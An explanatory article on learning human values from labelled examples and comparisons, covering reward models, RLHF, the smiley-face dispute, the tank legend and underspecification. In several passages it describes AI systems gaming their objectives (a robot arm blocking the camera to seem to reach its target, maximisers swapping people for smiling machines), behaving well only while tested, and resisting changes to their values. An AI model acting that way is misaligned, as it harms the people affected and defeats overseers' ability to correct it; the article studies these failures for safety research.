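# Learning human values from labelled examples: shortcuts, ambiguity and proposed remedies

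## How can a machine learn values from labelled examples?

Value learning is an area of AI safety research on how to get a machine to infer from data what people consider good, instead of giving it a definition written in advance. One common method uses labelled examples, each of which pairs a case with a human verdict on it. The case can be an outcome, an answer to a question or a pair of answers, and the verdict can be "good", "bad" or "the first is better". A value learner is a system that infers from such examples how good outcomes or actions are. It uses supervised learning, the technique that also sorts photographs and filters junk mail.

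### Supervised learning

Suppose a company wants its phones to find every picture of a cat in a photo library. Nobody knows how to write a rule that identifies a cat from pixels, so engineers collect perhaps 10,000 photographs and pay people to label each one "cat" or "no cat". The program receives each photograph as a list of numbers for the colour and brightness of its pixels. From these numbers it computes features, which are properties of the input that may help to predict the label, such as pointed ears, the texture of fur, or a sofa in the background. Engineers used to choose the features by hand, but in a neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, they form during training.

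The network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights, to turn the features into a probability that the picture shows a cat. The weights start out random, so the first probabilities are useless. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the labels. A standard choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. For a picture of a cat, the loss is −ln 0.9, about 0.11, if the network gave "cat" a probability of 90%, and −ln 0.1, about 2.30, if it gave "cat" only 10%. Confident mistakes therefore produce a large loss. An algorithm calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the average loss on a batch of photographs. It changes all the weights slightly in those directions, then repeats the process with new batches many thousands of times.

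A big enough network could reach a low loss by memorising the photographs. To rule that out, the engineers keep back perhaps 1,000 of the 10,000 during training and measure accuracy on those afterwards, which is called the held-out test. The training and test photographs come from the same collection, with the same kinds of scene in the same proportions. This range and frequency of cases is called the training distribution. If the collection came from people photographing their pets at home, then 98% on the held-out test is an estimate of accuracy only on further pictures of pets at home.

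### Why people learn values instead of writing them down

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) applies this approach to human values. Soares wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of very capable AI. A formal criterion for recognising a cat is nearly impossible to write by hand, but people can train a machine to recognise cats. Human goals are complicated and depend on culture and context, so perhaps a machine could learn them from examples too. The paper then argues that the machine may learn the wrong value.

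Hand-written goals look bad on inspection. An instruction to cure cancer does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people as test subjects. Its writer can forbid both, but then has to think of everything else that needs forbidding. Soares also discusses the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's suggestion that a machine would become curious and creative if its goal were to find data with regularities that it could not predict before but could quickly learn. Soares points out that a machine could meet this goal very effectively without showing what anyone would call curiosity. It could build devices that produce long encrypted sequences and then reveal the key, which would turn apparent noise into perfect regularity at once.

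The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* argues more directly for learning from data, because small errors in a written specification can lead to bad results, while machine learning is particularly good at finding the right hypothesis among a vast number. The approach is "ambitious" because it aims to surpass human performance, which a machine that imitates people can at best match. It tries to infer a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome according to how desirable it is. A machine more capable than any person could then maximise that function and do better, by human standards, than humans would have done themselves.

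### What takes the place of the picture and its label

In Soares's version, the learner works like the cat recogniser but classifies outcomes instead of images. The machine uses a causal model of the world to predict what each available action would lead to, rates the predicted outcomes, and takes the action whose outcome is rated best. Labelled examples change the ratings. Labels can be more detailed than "good" or "bad". In one of Soares's toy cases, programmers who want a machine to produce diamond label each outcome with the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Soares offers the design as a simplification for thinking about the problem. Current systems mostly learn from text, which is labelled differently.

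A written moral judgement pairs a short description of an act with a verdict, for example "I told my brother the interview was at ten, knowing it was at nine" with the label "wrong". The network receives the words as numbers, as it does pixels, and can be trained with the same loss. Companies also write such verdicts about the behaviour of their own models. OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reproduces one of its examples, in which a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The answer marked as compliant helps with the plan directly, while the one marked as a violation opens with ethical questions about starting such a company.

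A demonstration is a good response that serves as the label itself, without an explicit verdict. In supervised fine-tuning, the network is trained to give a higher probability to each successive word of that response. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company taught that model when to refuse a request by fine-tuning it on responses that reason about the refusal policy, then continued with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts. A demonstration shows one good way to respond, but not how much worse the alternatives would have been.

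Comparisons give a machine some information about human values. A person sees two answers to the same question, or two recordings of a robot attempting the same task, and picks the better one. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) write in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that the method is popular because people often find preferences easier to give than demonstrations or numerical scores, since a preference requires neither expert skill nor fine-grained feedback. Someone who could not write a good letter of condolence, or say whether a given letter deserves a six or a seven out of ten, can usually tell which of two letters is better.

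### From comparisons to scores

A comparison by itself only ranks two things. To judge an answer that no person has seen, the machine needs a score for each answer separately, and the usual bridge between the two is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that people choose the higher-scoring answer more reliably the further apart the scores are:

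P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If answer A has a score of 2.0 and answer B has a score of 0.5, then r(B) − r(A) is −1.5, exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, and the probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.22), or about 82%. The remaining 18% accounts for people who disagree and people who make mistakes. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A scores 1 point higher, and 95% if A scores 3 points higher.

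The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing, and a score of 2.0 has no meaning on its own. The formula also predicts preferences for pairs that nobody has compared. If A is 1 point above B, and B is 1 point above C, then A is 2 points above C, and people should prefer A to C about 88% of the time.

A reward model is a network that takes in an answer and outputs such a score. It is trained by ordinary supervised learning, with a pair of answers as the input and the person's choice as the label. Tien and colleagues describe this training as maximising a likelihood. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities that the formula gives to each recorded choice in the data set, and training adjusts the weights to make this product as large as possible. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is the same loss as in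 the cat recogniser.

In the worked case, if the person chose A, the loss is −ln 0.82, about 0.20, and training barely changes the weights. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.70, and training raises the score of B and lowers the score of A, each in proportion to 0.82, the probability the model had given to A. If training could change the scores directly, a step of 0.82 would lower A from 2.0 to 1.18 and raise B from 0.5 to 1.32, so the model would slightly favour B. In practice the steps are much smaller and change the weights, which all answers share, so a choice about one pair also shifts the scores of other answers with similar features.

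For a robot, the reward model scores a trajectory, which is the whole sequence of situations and actions in one attempt at a task. The trajectory's score is the sum of the scores of its steps. In one task used by Tien and colleagues, a robot had to bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and the features included the spoon's position relative to the mouth. The researchers wrote a reward function themselves and had a computer generate the preferences from it, so that they would know the right answer. After training on 52,326 comparisons, the reward model agreed with 97.6% of the preferences in its held-out test.

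### From scores to behaviour

A reward model only scores outputs. The system that acts or answers is called the policy, and for a chatbot the policy is the language model itself. In the usual sequence, described in the overview *Large Language Models* (2026), the policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization, adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The cycle then repeats with new answers. The reward model stands in for the human judge, who could not read every answer the policy generates during training.

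Developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The policy is then trained to maximise the average score minus β times a measure of how far its probabilities have drifted, where the developers choose β. The best possible policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If A and B from the example were the only possible answers, and equally probable at the start, then with β = 1 the trained policy would give A about 82% of the time. With β = 0.5 it would give A 95% of the time, and with β = 0.1 practically 100%, so a small β makes the policy almost always give an answer that people only moderately prefer.

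Direct preference optimization is a shorter route that needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but computes an answer's score from the policy itself, as β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's current probability and its probability at the start of training. Training on the human comparisons then adjusts the policy directly.

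### What the developers use in 2026

Several of the largest developers still use human preferences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the company engages workers through data-work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) states that human-preference data was also part of the later training of the Gemini 3 Pro family. Microsoft AI (2026) describes a reinforcement learning stage in which its model MAI-Thinking-1 learns, among other things, to follow human preference and safety signals. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* more vaguely describes reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals", which may or may not mean comparisons.

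OpenAI's practice is less clear. The training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before it answers, and explains how this reasoning lets the model follow the company's written guidelines. It does not mention human comparisons. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists data created by staff and vendors, some of it with experienced professionals, along with user interactions and synthetic examples from earlier GPT models. This data may well include comparisons. The companies generally name the kinds of feedback they use but not the amounts, so outsiders cannot tell what share of a model's training rests on human choices.

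Developers now use written specifications alongside comparisons. Anthropic trains its models toward a long document about their intended character and values, which the company says in *Claude's Constitution* plays a crucial role in training. OpenAI uses the Model Spec both as a target for training and as a standard for evaluation. These specifications work together with examples. OpenAI includes pairs of good and bad answers in the Model Spec to show where a principle's boundary lies, and it does not expect explicit rules to capture everything that matters about a model's behaviour.

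Other models have also taken over part of the judging. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preference comparisons and rubrics as the two dominant forms of feedback for tasks where no program can check the answer. A rubric is a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, and a grader model can apply it on its own. In one experiment, *Rubricon* (2026) trained a language model on 1,204 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of health questions, using a second model to score each answer against machine-generated rubrics. The second model also graded answers to 500 held-out prompts, but with rubrics written by experts.

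Developers can skip the judge when a program can check the answer, but no such test exists for whether a letter of condolence is kind. The reinforcement learning for the language model Mellum 2 used only tasks with an unambiguous automatic test of correctness. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) justifies this choice as a way to avoid training a reward model whose noise could swamp the signal.

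## What is the argument that the machine may learn the wrong value?

A value learner can fit every label in its training data and still rate a terrible outcome highly. The argument for this developed in a dispute over a proposal that involved smiling faces and closely resembles today's reward models.

### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001) wanted future machines to love people instead of obeying laws, because he thought any set of laws would be ambiguous and a very intelligent machine would look for the loopholes. He proposed that engineers start with a fairly simple machine that learns to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language. They would then permanently wire what it had learned into a more intelligent machine, to reward that machine when people are happy and punish it when they are not. In the terms used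 for chatbots, the recogniser is a reward model and the more intelligent machine is the policy.

Hibbard saw some of the danger and warned against reducing a machine's values to one number, such as average happiness, because the deaths of unhappy people would raise the average.

In 2006 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used the proposal as an example of technical failure. If the recogniser gives a tiny picture of a smiley face the same score as a smiling person, a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human) might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces.

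Hibbard (2006), in the email *Re: Two draft papers*, objected that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, machines will recognise human expressions better than people do and will not mistake tiny pictures for them. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) also called the scenario contradictory because it assumes a machine that is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a face.

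Yudkowsky (2006), in an email also headed *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that the machine runs its code and does not reject it if the results look silly. A far larger network trained on the same examples could learn the same rule, and its outputs would look foolish only to someone who knew what the programmers had wanted.

A superintelligence could surely detect the difference between a person and a picture, but it would act on that difference only if its score depended on it. *Magical Categories*, a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, distinguishes telling two images apart from deciding which of them counts as a smile. A program can do the first by comparing pixels, but the second requires a rule. In the essay's example, the training data consist of three smiles with positive labels, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car with negative ones. Two rules can fit all of these labels even though one counts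 molecular smiley faces as smiles and the other doesn't. People feel certain that the tiny faces don't count because they know what the rule is for. If they were sorting paintings instead, they would count the Mona Lisa's painted smile.

In Hibbard's revised plan from 2004, the machine keeps updating its idea of happiness, and human agreement reinforces the updates. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would recur, because the machine could mass-produce things that resemble programmers saying yes.

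In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) later conceded a different error, which was that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. That could happen even if the recogniser never mistook a picture for a person. Hibbard still rejected the claim about smiley faces and called it "moot" given the real mistake. A footnote in *The Value Learning Problem* wrongly cites the 2012 note as Hibbard's admission that the machine would build smiling imitations of people.

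### Soares's unforeseen inductions

Soares generalised the example into a warning about training data, under the heading "unforeseen inductions". A workshop on AI ethics accepted a revised version of the paper in 2016, according to a note later added to *New report* (2015), the paper's announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Suppose programmers label real cases of happy people high and real cases of pointless suffering low, and every label is correct. They want the system to learn the intended rule, which is something like "happy people are valuable". But the simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, and a mechanical puppet can meet that description. Proclaiming happiness is an incidental feature, meaning that it accompanies the high labels in training but is not why people gave them. A learned rule that relies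 on such a feature is a shortcut, and it works only while the feature and the intended value occur together.

Soares finds it entirely plausible that nobody would think to include a smiling puppet with a low label in the data. He asks how many other points are missing because they seem too obvious to mention.

### The tank story

Soares illustrates the danger with a well-known story. Researchers wanted a program to recognise tanks hidden among trees, so they photographed empty woods on a sunny day and woods with tanks on a cloudy day. The program did extremely well on the held-out pictures but poorly on new ones, because it had learned to measure brightness.

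*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives a different version, in which the US Army wanted to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones, and the Soviet tanks were the ones photographed in sunshine. Nobody tried the network on new pictures. The researchers became suspicious because it performed so well, looked at the photographs and noticed the difference in weather.

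Both papers cite a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, but its version of the story differs from theirs. In it, the task is to find hidden tanks, as in Soares, but the tanks stand in the sun and the empty woods are under cloud. The article also calls the story a "legend". In *Detecting Tanks*, a blog post about the search for a source, jefftk (2015) points out that Hubert Dreyfus repeated the passage almost word for word in a 1992 book but left out "the legend of".

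The essayist Gwern collected many more versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found that nearly every detail varies. The photographs show American tanks, Soviet tanks or plywood cutouts, and the network relies on the clouds, the shadows or how the film was developed. None of the citations leads back to an experiment.

The story most likely began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who described it in a 2013 email to Yudkowsky. About fifty years earlier, at a talk in Los Angeles about a network that could detect tanks in pictures, Fredkin suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. As far as anyone knows, nobody tested this. Gwern guesses that the talk described the work of Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who built a tank recogniser for the US Army in the early 1960s. Their 1964 paper mentions no failure, and an earlier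 report from the same project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images. If Gwern's guess is right, the real system may have been unable to make the mistake Fredkin suggested.

The argument's logic holds without the story, because "bright means no tank" fits Soares's set of photographs whether or not any network ever learned it. But the argument does lose evidence that networks really learn such rules, that competent researchers overlook them, and that the resulting failure is as complete as in the story.

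Real cases give the argument some support. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, had students photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and looked different on different days. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a map of which parts of each image influenced its output showed that it relied on the bubbles and ignored the insects. In a competition to classify fish from photographs, one entrant's network did very well at first and then failed on the organisers' validation images, because it had learned to identify the species from the boat in the picture.

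Failures are usually less complete than in the tank story. Gwern cites a 2011 study by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, in which a car recogniser's score fell from 57% to 36% when it was moved from one image collection to another. The drop was large, but the program had clearly learned something about cars. Gwern concludes that the problem is real but that the tank story exaggerates it.

### The argument step by step

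Put together, the case made by Yudkowsky and Soares has five premises:

1. The labelled examples vary along only a few of the dimensions that people care about.
2. A simple rule that ignores the other dimensions fits the labels, and the system learns it.
3. Designers do not add the examples that would rule it out, because those cases seem too obvious to label.
4. A system that acts on the learned rule looks for the outcome with the highest score.
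5. At that outcome, the learned rule and the intended value come apart.

The conclusion is that the system brings about something people consider bad, even though it agrees with all the labels they gave.

The premise about missing dimensions is the safest. Soares places all possible outcomes along three axes: the number of human-shaped objects that seem to show positive emotion, their average size, and their average moral worth. Nearly everything in human experience lies in one small region, where the objects are about two metres tall and have the moral worth of a person. Labels from that region give almost no information about how to value outcomes outside it. New technology can also raise questions that older examples never touched. Yudkowsky's example is a patient on life support with severe brain damage. A machine could not learn from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece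 whether switching off the equipment is murder, because no ancient Greek was ever in that condition.

The argument depends heavily on the premise that training produces the simple rule, which is much less certain. Many rules fit any set of labels, and Soares says only that the simplest generalisation may be the wrong one. Taylor and colleagues go further and expect a classifier to find very simple boundaries such as brightness. Dietterich's bubbles example supports them. Gwern argues that a modern image network would be unlikely to rely on brightness in particular, because engineers routinely standardise the pixels and train on brightened, darkened and cropped copies of each picture. They also tend to start from a network that has already learned a thousand categories from over a million varied photographs, and few shortcuts work across that many categories. Only experiments can show how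 often training produces the simple rule.

The claim that designers will overlook some cases is hard to demonstrate, because a case is no longer overlooked once someone names it. Smiling puppets are now so well known in the field that a careful team would label some as worthless. The claim must therefore be that there are other cases nobody has thought of. According to Yudkowsky, people miss these cases because they use their own values to decide what a concept covers without noticing, so their verdict feels like a plain fact about the object.

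Soares describes an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, published in 2002, that provides some indirect evidence. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best designs found so far, to develop a circuit that oscillates. In a simulation containing every feature that people thought relevant, the algorithm would have produced a self-contained oscillator. On real hardware, it turned the circuit board's tracks into a radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. The experimenters knew their equipment well but had not considered this possibility. Soares therefore wants value learners that can identify relevant features people have overlooked and ask about them.

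Whether the system looks for the highest score depends on its design. The machine in Soares's paper does, because it always takes the best-rated action, while a classifier that only sorts pictures does not. Chatbots fall between the two, because developers often penalise the policy, with a strength of β, for drifting from the original model. Suppose a strange answer has an original probability of one in a million, and the reward model wrongly scores it 5 points above all the others. The earlier formula for the best possible policy gives that answer a probability of about 0.015% with β = 1, about 2% with β = 0.5, and practically 100% with β = 0.1. A strong penalty can therefore keep a policy away from an error that it would exploit under a weak one. Soares mentions systems that pursue their goals less forcefully as a promising line of research, but does not cover them in the paper.

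### Why the rule and the value part at the highest score

Two rules can differ and still lead to the same action, so the last premise requires a reason why the best outcome would differ between them. Soares takes one from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If a goal depends on only some of the variables in a situation, a system that maximises it will often push the others to extreme values, because the variables compete for the same resources. People may care a great deal about one of those others. For example, a machine that maximises the number of smiles would tend to produce small, simple things that smile rather than large, conscious people, because the simpler things use fewer resources.

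Suppose the machine has 1,000 units of resources, a flourishing person requires 10 units and a smiling machine requires 0.01. The intended rule gives one point for each flourishing person, but the learned rule gives one point for each human-shaped thing that smiles.

| Use of the 1,000 units | Points under the learned rule | Points under the intended rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 people | 100 | 100 |
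| 50 people and 50,000 machines | 50,050 | 50 |
| 100,000 machines | 100,000 | 0 |

Under the learned rule, each person takes up resources that could have produced 1,000 machines, so including a person lowers the score by a net 999 points. Because the score rises steadily with every person removed, the highest-scoring plan contains no people, rather than a compromise between people and machines. Soares compares this to a theorem in linear programming (a branch of mathematics about maximising a quantity under limits) that places the maximum at a corner of the space of options.

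The machines can outscore the people even if the recogniser gives each machine only a small fraction of a person's score. At one five-hundredth of a person's score each, 100,000 machines total 200 points, against 100 for the people. Because a machine is a thousand times cheaper, the people come out ahead only if each machine scores less than a thousandth of a point. This weakens Hibbard's reply about recognition accuracy, since a recogniser that is excellent by ordinary standards may still make a small error that, added up over enough machines, exceeds the people's total.

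The timing of the failure also depends on prices. If a smiling machine costs 20 units, a system that follows the learned rule chooses 100 people over 50 machines, as intended. Once the price falls below 10 units, the best plan under that rule switches from all people to all machines. Yudkowsky describes the same change as the end of the system's childhood. While the system is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it seems to work.

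If programmers forbid one bad outcome, the system moves to the next. Suppose they ban the machines, and a drugged, smiling person uses 4 units. The highest score is then 250, which the system gets by producing drugged people. Soares expects a ban on drugs to lead to something like direct manipulation of the brain's pleasure centres. Each ban removes one way to get a high count, but the system is still maximising the count.

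### Why mistakes are worse for a value learner

The tank recogniser in the story receives its pictures from someone else. It makes a mistake only when a tank appears in the wrong weather, so the damage depends on how often that happens. A value learner that acts on its ratings chooses to bring about the outcomes with the highest scores, so it is more likely to choose an outcome that the learned rule overrates. Even if the rule is wrong about only one possible outcome in a million, a thorough search may find that outcome.

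Gwern worries less about biased data than about systems that pursue the wrong objective. Better algorithms make this problem worse, because a more capable system pursues the wrong objective more effectively. In one of Gwern's examples, a simulated robot arm got its reward from a network trained to predict human evaluations. The arm learned to stop between the camera and its target, so it looked as if it had reached the target when it had not.

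Mistakes are also harder to notice in a value learner than in a tank detector. Anyone can check a photograph for a tank, and in most versions of the story a new set of pictures exposes the error. Soares warns that a dimension missing from a value learner's training data will probably be missing from the tests too, since the same people design both. A held-out test cannot reveal the gap, because its examples come from the training distribution. A capable system might also recognize that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over.

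Gwern argues that biased data tends to be a self-limiting problem, because each error a working system makes becomes a new training example. This is a good reason for optimism when errors are small and people can recognise them, but less so if the system behaves well until it can do something drastic. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the programmers correct the machine only once it is already a superintelligence, when their frowns count for little against the vast number of tiny smiling faces it can produce. Correction also requires that the system still accepts new labels and connects them to the right things in the world. Soares treats these as separate difficulties, because a system might resist changes to its values, and its model of the world might change so much that the old labels no longer refer to anything in it.

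## Why do the examples not settle which rule is learned?

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument holds only if some wrong rule fits all the labels and the training method picks such a rule. Simple counting shows that at least one wrong rule nearly always fits. Whether training picks one depends on how networks learn, which is a question for experiments.

### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose a value learner describes each case by three yes-or-no features: whether the individual fares well, whether it smiles and whether it has a brain. These features give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of case. A rule assigns "good" or "bad" to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The programmers want the learner to learn "good if the individual fares well".

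In the training data, the three features always occur together. Every good example is a thriving, smiling person, and every bad example is something like a heap of rubble, which has none of the three features. The labels therefore cover only two of the eight possible combinations of features. The other six could each be judged good or bad, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit the data perfectly. A million more examples of the same two kinds would still leave 64. The table shows the three simplest.

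| Case | Label in training | "Good if it fares well" | "Good if it smiles" | "Good if it has a brain" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thriving person, smiling | good | good | good | good |
| Heap of rubble | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Smiling machine that feels nothing | none | bad | good | bad |
| Miserable person | none | bad | bad | good |
| Miserable person forcing a smile | none | bad | good | good |
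| Contented person with a straight face | none | good | bad | good |
| Thriving artificial mind, smiling | none | good | good | bad |
| Thriving artificial mind, not smiling | none | good | bad | bad |

Of the 64 rules, 32 classify the smiling machine as good and 32 as bad. The rules split evenly on every other unlabelled kind too, so counting the surviving rules gives no reason to expect either verdict. If the programmers label the smiling machine "bad", 32 rules remain. "Good if it smiles" is eliminated, but "good if it has a brain" is not, and a system that follows that rule would value a miserable person as highly as a happy one.

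Adding features greatly increases the number of possible rules. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 kinds of case and 2¹⁰²⁴ rules, a number with 309 digits. Even if people labelled 1,000 of those kinds, about 17 million rules would still fit the labels.

All 64 rules also score 100% on a held-out test, which contains the same two kinds of case. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes the general case using the set of all rules whose average loss on the training distribution is below some small number ε. Any two rules in this set make nearly the same predictions on that distribution, so further samples from it cannot distinguish them. In one of the paper's examples, many chest X-rays of people with a collapsed lung show a thin drain, which doctors insert to treat the condition. A classifier that looks for the drain can do well on these images but worse on untreated patients,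 who are the ones it is meant to find.

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues called this condition underspecification and warned that models that score equally on held-out tests can behave differently once deployed. Philosophers have long discussed the same condition in science, where they call it underdetermination.

### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman published a famous example of underdetermination in 1954. An emerald is "grue" if it is examined before some future date t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the records equally well, but they predict different colours for the first emerald examined after t.

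The grammar and logic of the two hypotheses give no reason to prefer "green" to "grue", even though in English only "grue" has a definition that mentions a date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* explains that this difference depends on which words are basic. If "bleen" is the reverse of "grue", meaning blue before t and green afterwards, then people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic words would have to define "green" as "grue if someone examines it before t, and otherwise bleen". In their language, the definition of "green" would mention a date.

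Goodman's own solution is to prefer, between two hypotheses with equal evidence, the one whose words are better entrenched. "Green" is better entrenched than "grue" because people have used it in far more past generalisations.

The riddle shows that any learner needs some prior preference among concepts, in addition to evidence and logic. Some preferences may still be better than others, and it may still be reasonable for people to expect emeralds to be green.

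Entrenchment rules out "grue", but it does little to help the value learner. "Smiles" and "fares well" are both old and ordinary descriptions, and neither is obviously better entrenched. Goodman called two conflicting hypotheses "nonprojectible" if both have support and neither overrides the other, meaning that nobody should extend either of them to new cases yet. Someone who knew only the labels in the toy example should therefore give no verdict on the smiling machine. An ordinary classifier, however, produces a probability for any input, and ordinary training does not push that probability towards 50% on unfamiliar inputs.

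### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved a related result in computer science in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with bowls of oatmeal that are tasty or not, depending on temperature, colour and smell. Someone has tasted six of the eight possible kinds of bowl, which leaves four possible rules for the other two. Whatever an algorithm predicts for those two bowls, it gets both right under one rule, one right under two rules, and neither right under the fourth. Averaged over the four rules, it is right half the time, which is no better than guessing. This holds even for an algorithm that always predicts the opposite of the pattern it has seen.

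Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the conclusion, drawn by some writers, that all learning algorithms are equally good. The average gives the same weight to every possible truth about the unseen cases, which amounts to assuming that past examples carry no information about new ones. Nobody could learn anything in such a world, but there is no reason to think the real world is like that.

A weaker claim holds without the assumption. Every algorithm whose only input is data does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. Every such algorithm therefore has an inductive bias, a built-in set of assumptions that determines where it succeeds. In *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), Sterkenburg adds that engineers can have good reasons for these assumptions, because they often know something about the subject. So the theorem implies that success in learning values from examples depends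 on how well the algorithm's assumptions suit the task, not that such learning must fail.

Learning theory also offers a guarantee, which Sterkenburg describes. If an algorithm has enough examples and chooses the rule with the fewest training errors from a sufficiently limited set, that rule will very probably be almost as accurate as the best one in the set. But accuracy here means the chance of a correct verdict on a case drawn from the training distribution. Smiling machines never occur in the toy distribution, so a rule can be wrong about all of them and still count as perfectly accurate.

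The assumptions built into neural networks seem to suit much real data. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. By this measure, real data sets are far simpler than random ones, and networks are also biased towards simple patterns. The researchers turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images, and networks designed for photographs still generalised well on them. The language model GPT-3 also gave much higher probabilities to simple number sequences than to complicated ones. This bias was stronger in larger versions of GPT-3, and even language models with random weights showed it to some degree.

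A preference for simplicity helps explain why networks learn so much from examples, but it does not single out the intended rule. "Good if it smiles" is as short as "good if it fares well", and a program that detects smiles in photographs is probably much shorter than one that detects welfare. A program's length also depends on the programming language, much as the simplicity of "green" depends on whether a language treats "green" or "grue" as a basic term.

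### What comparisons leave open

Human comparisons of answers to the same prompt also don't determine how a reward model's scores compare across prompts. Suppose a model gives two letters of condolence scores of 2.0 and 0.5, and two answers to a tax question scores of 1.0 and −1.0. If 100 is added to both tax scores, the model fits every comparison equally well, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores. Yet the worse tax answer now scores 99, while the better letter scores 2. More generally, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) state in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that shifting the scores by any function of the prompt leaves the likelihood unchanged. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its predictions on held-out pairs and the behaviour it leads to, and not reading its raw scores as absolute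 values.

This gap is mostly harmless for a chatbot, because it never has to choose between a letter and a tax answer. In the formula for the best possible policy, the extra 100 points multiply the weight of every answer to the tax question by the same factor, and that factor cancels out when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 100%.

*ResponseRank* (2025) points out that scores are comparable only between items or features linked by similar training comparisons. If people compare letters with letters and recipes with recipes, but never a letter with a recipe, the data don't determine how the two groups rank against each other. This matters more for the machine in Soares's paper, which ranks all outcomes on one scale.

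*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives a more optimistic result. If people see everything that happens, and the learner knows how likely they are to prefer any possible course of events to any other, then the total rewards are known up to a single constant, which doesn't affect the best policy. This narrows the problem, but the condition is demanding because the learner must know the probabilities even for pairs that nobody has ever compared, such as a world of people and a world of smiling machines.

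A more serious problem arises when two features always change together. Suppose a reward model scores an answer as a weighted sum of how accurate it is and how confident it sounds. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, for models of this kind, the training data give information only about the differences between the two answers in a pair. If the preferred answer is always one point more accurate and one point more confident, the gap in score is the sum of the two weights, and the data don't determine how that sum is divided between them. Three possible divisions are below, each applied to a new pair in which one answer is a point more accurate but a point less confident than the other.

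| Weight on accuracy | Weight on confidence | Predicted preference for the better answer in training pairs | Predicted preference for the accurate, hesitant answer in the new pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

All three models have the same training loss and held-out test score, however many pairs of this kind people compare. In practice, features are seldom perfectly correlated. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of formal tone, which tends to accompany questions about work. A few informal answers to such questions would in principle let a learner separate topic from tone, but when these answers are rare, it needs a lot of data to do so reliably.

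Choices also depend on more than how good the answers are. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a person who pays only partial attention and has default leanings, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer. In this model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B is the attention multiplied by the difference in value, plus the default. If people choose A 82% of the time, this logarithm is about 1.5. That could be because A is 1.5 points better and people pay full attention with no default. It could also be because B is 1 point better, people pay half attention, and a default of 2 points favours A, since 0.5 × (−1) + 2 = 1.5.

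The paper proves that any set of values can fit the choices in this way, so a larger reward model or more comparisons of the same kind will not recover the true values. But the proof allows a different default for every pair. If there are no defaults, the formula requires the more popular answer to be the better one, and only the size of the difference remains unknown. Developers who can plausibly limit the defaults can therefore learn a good deal.

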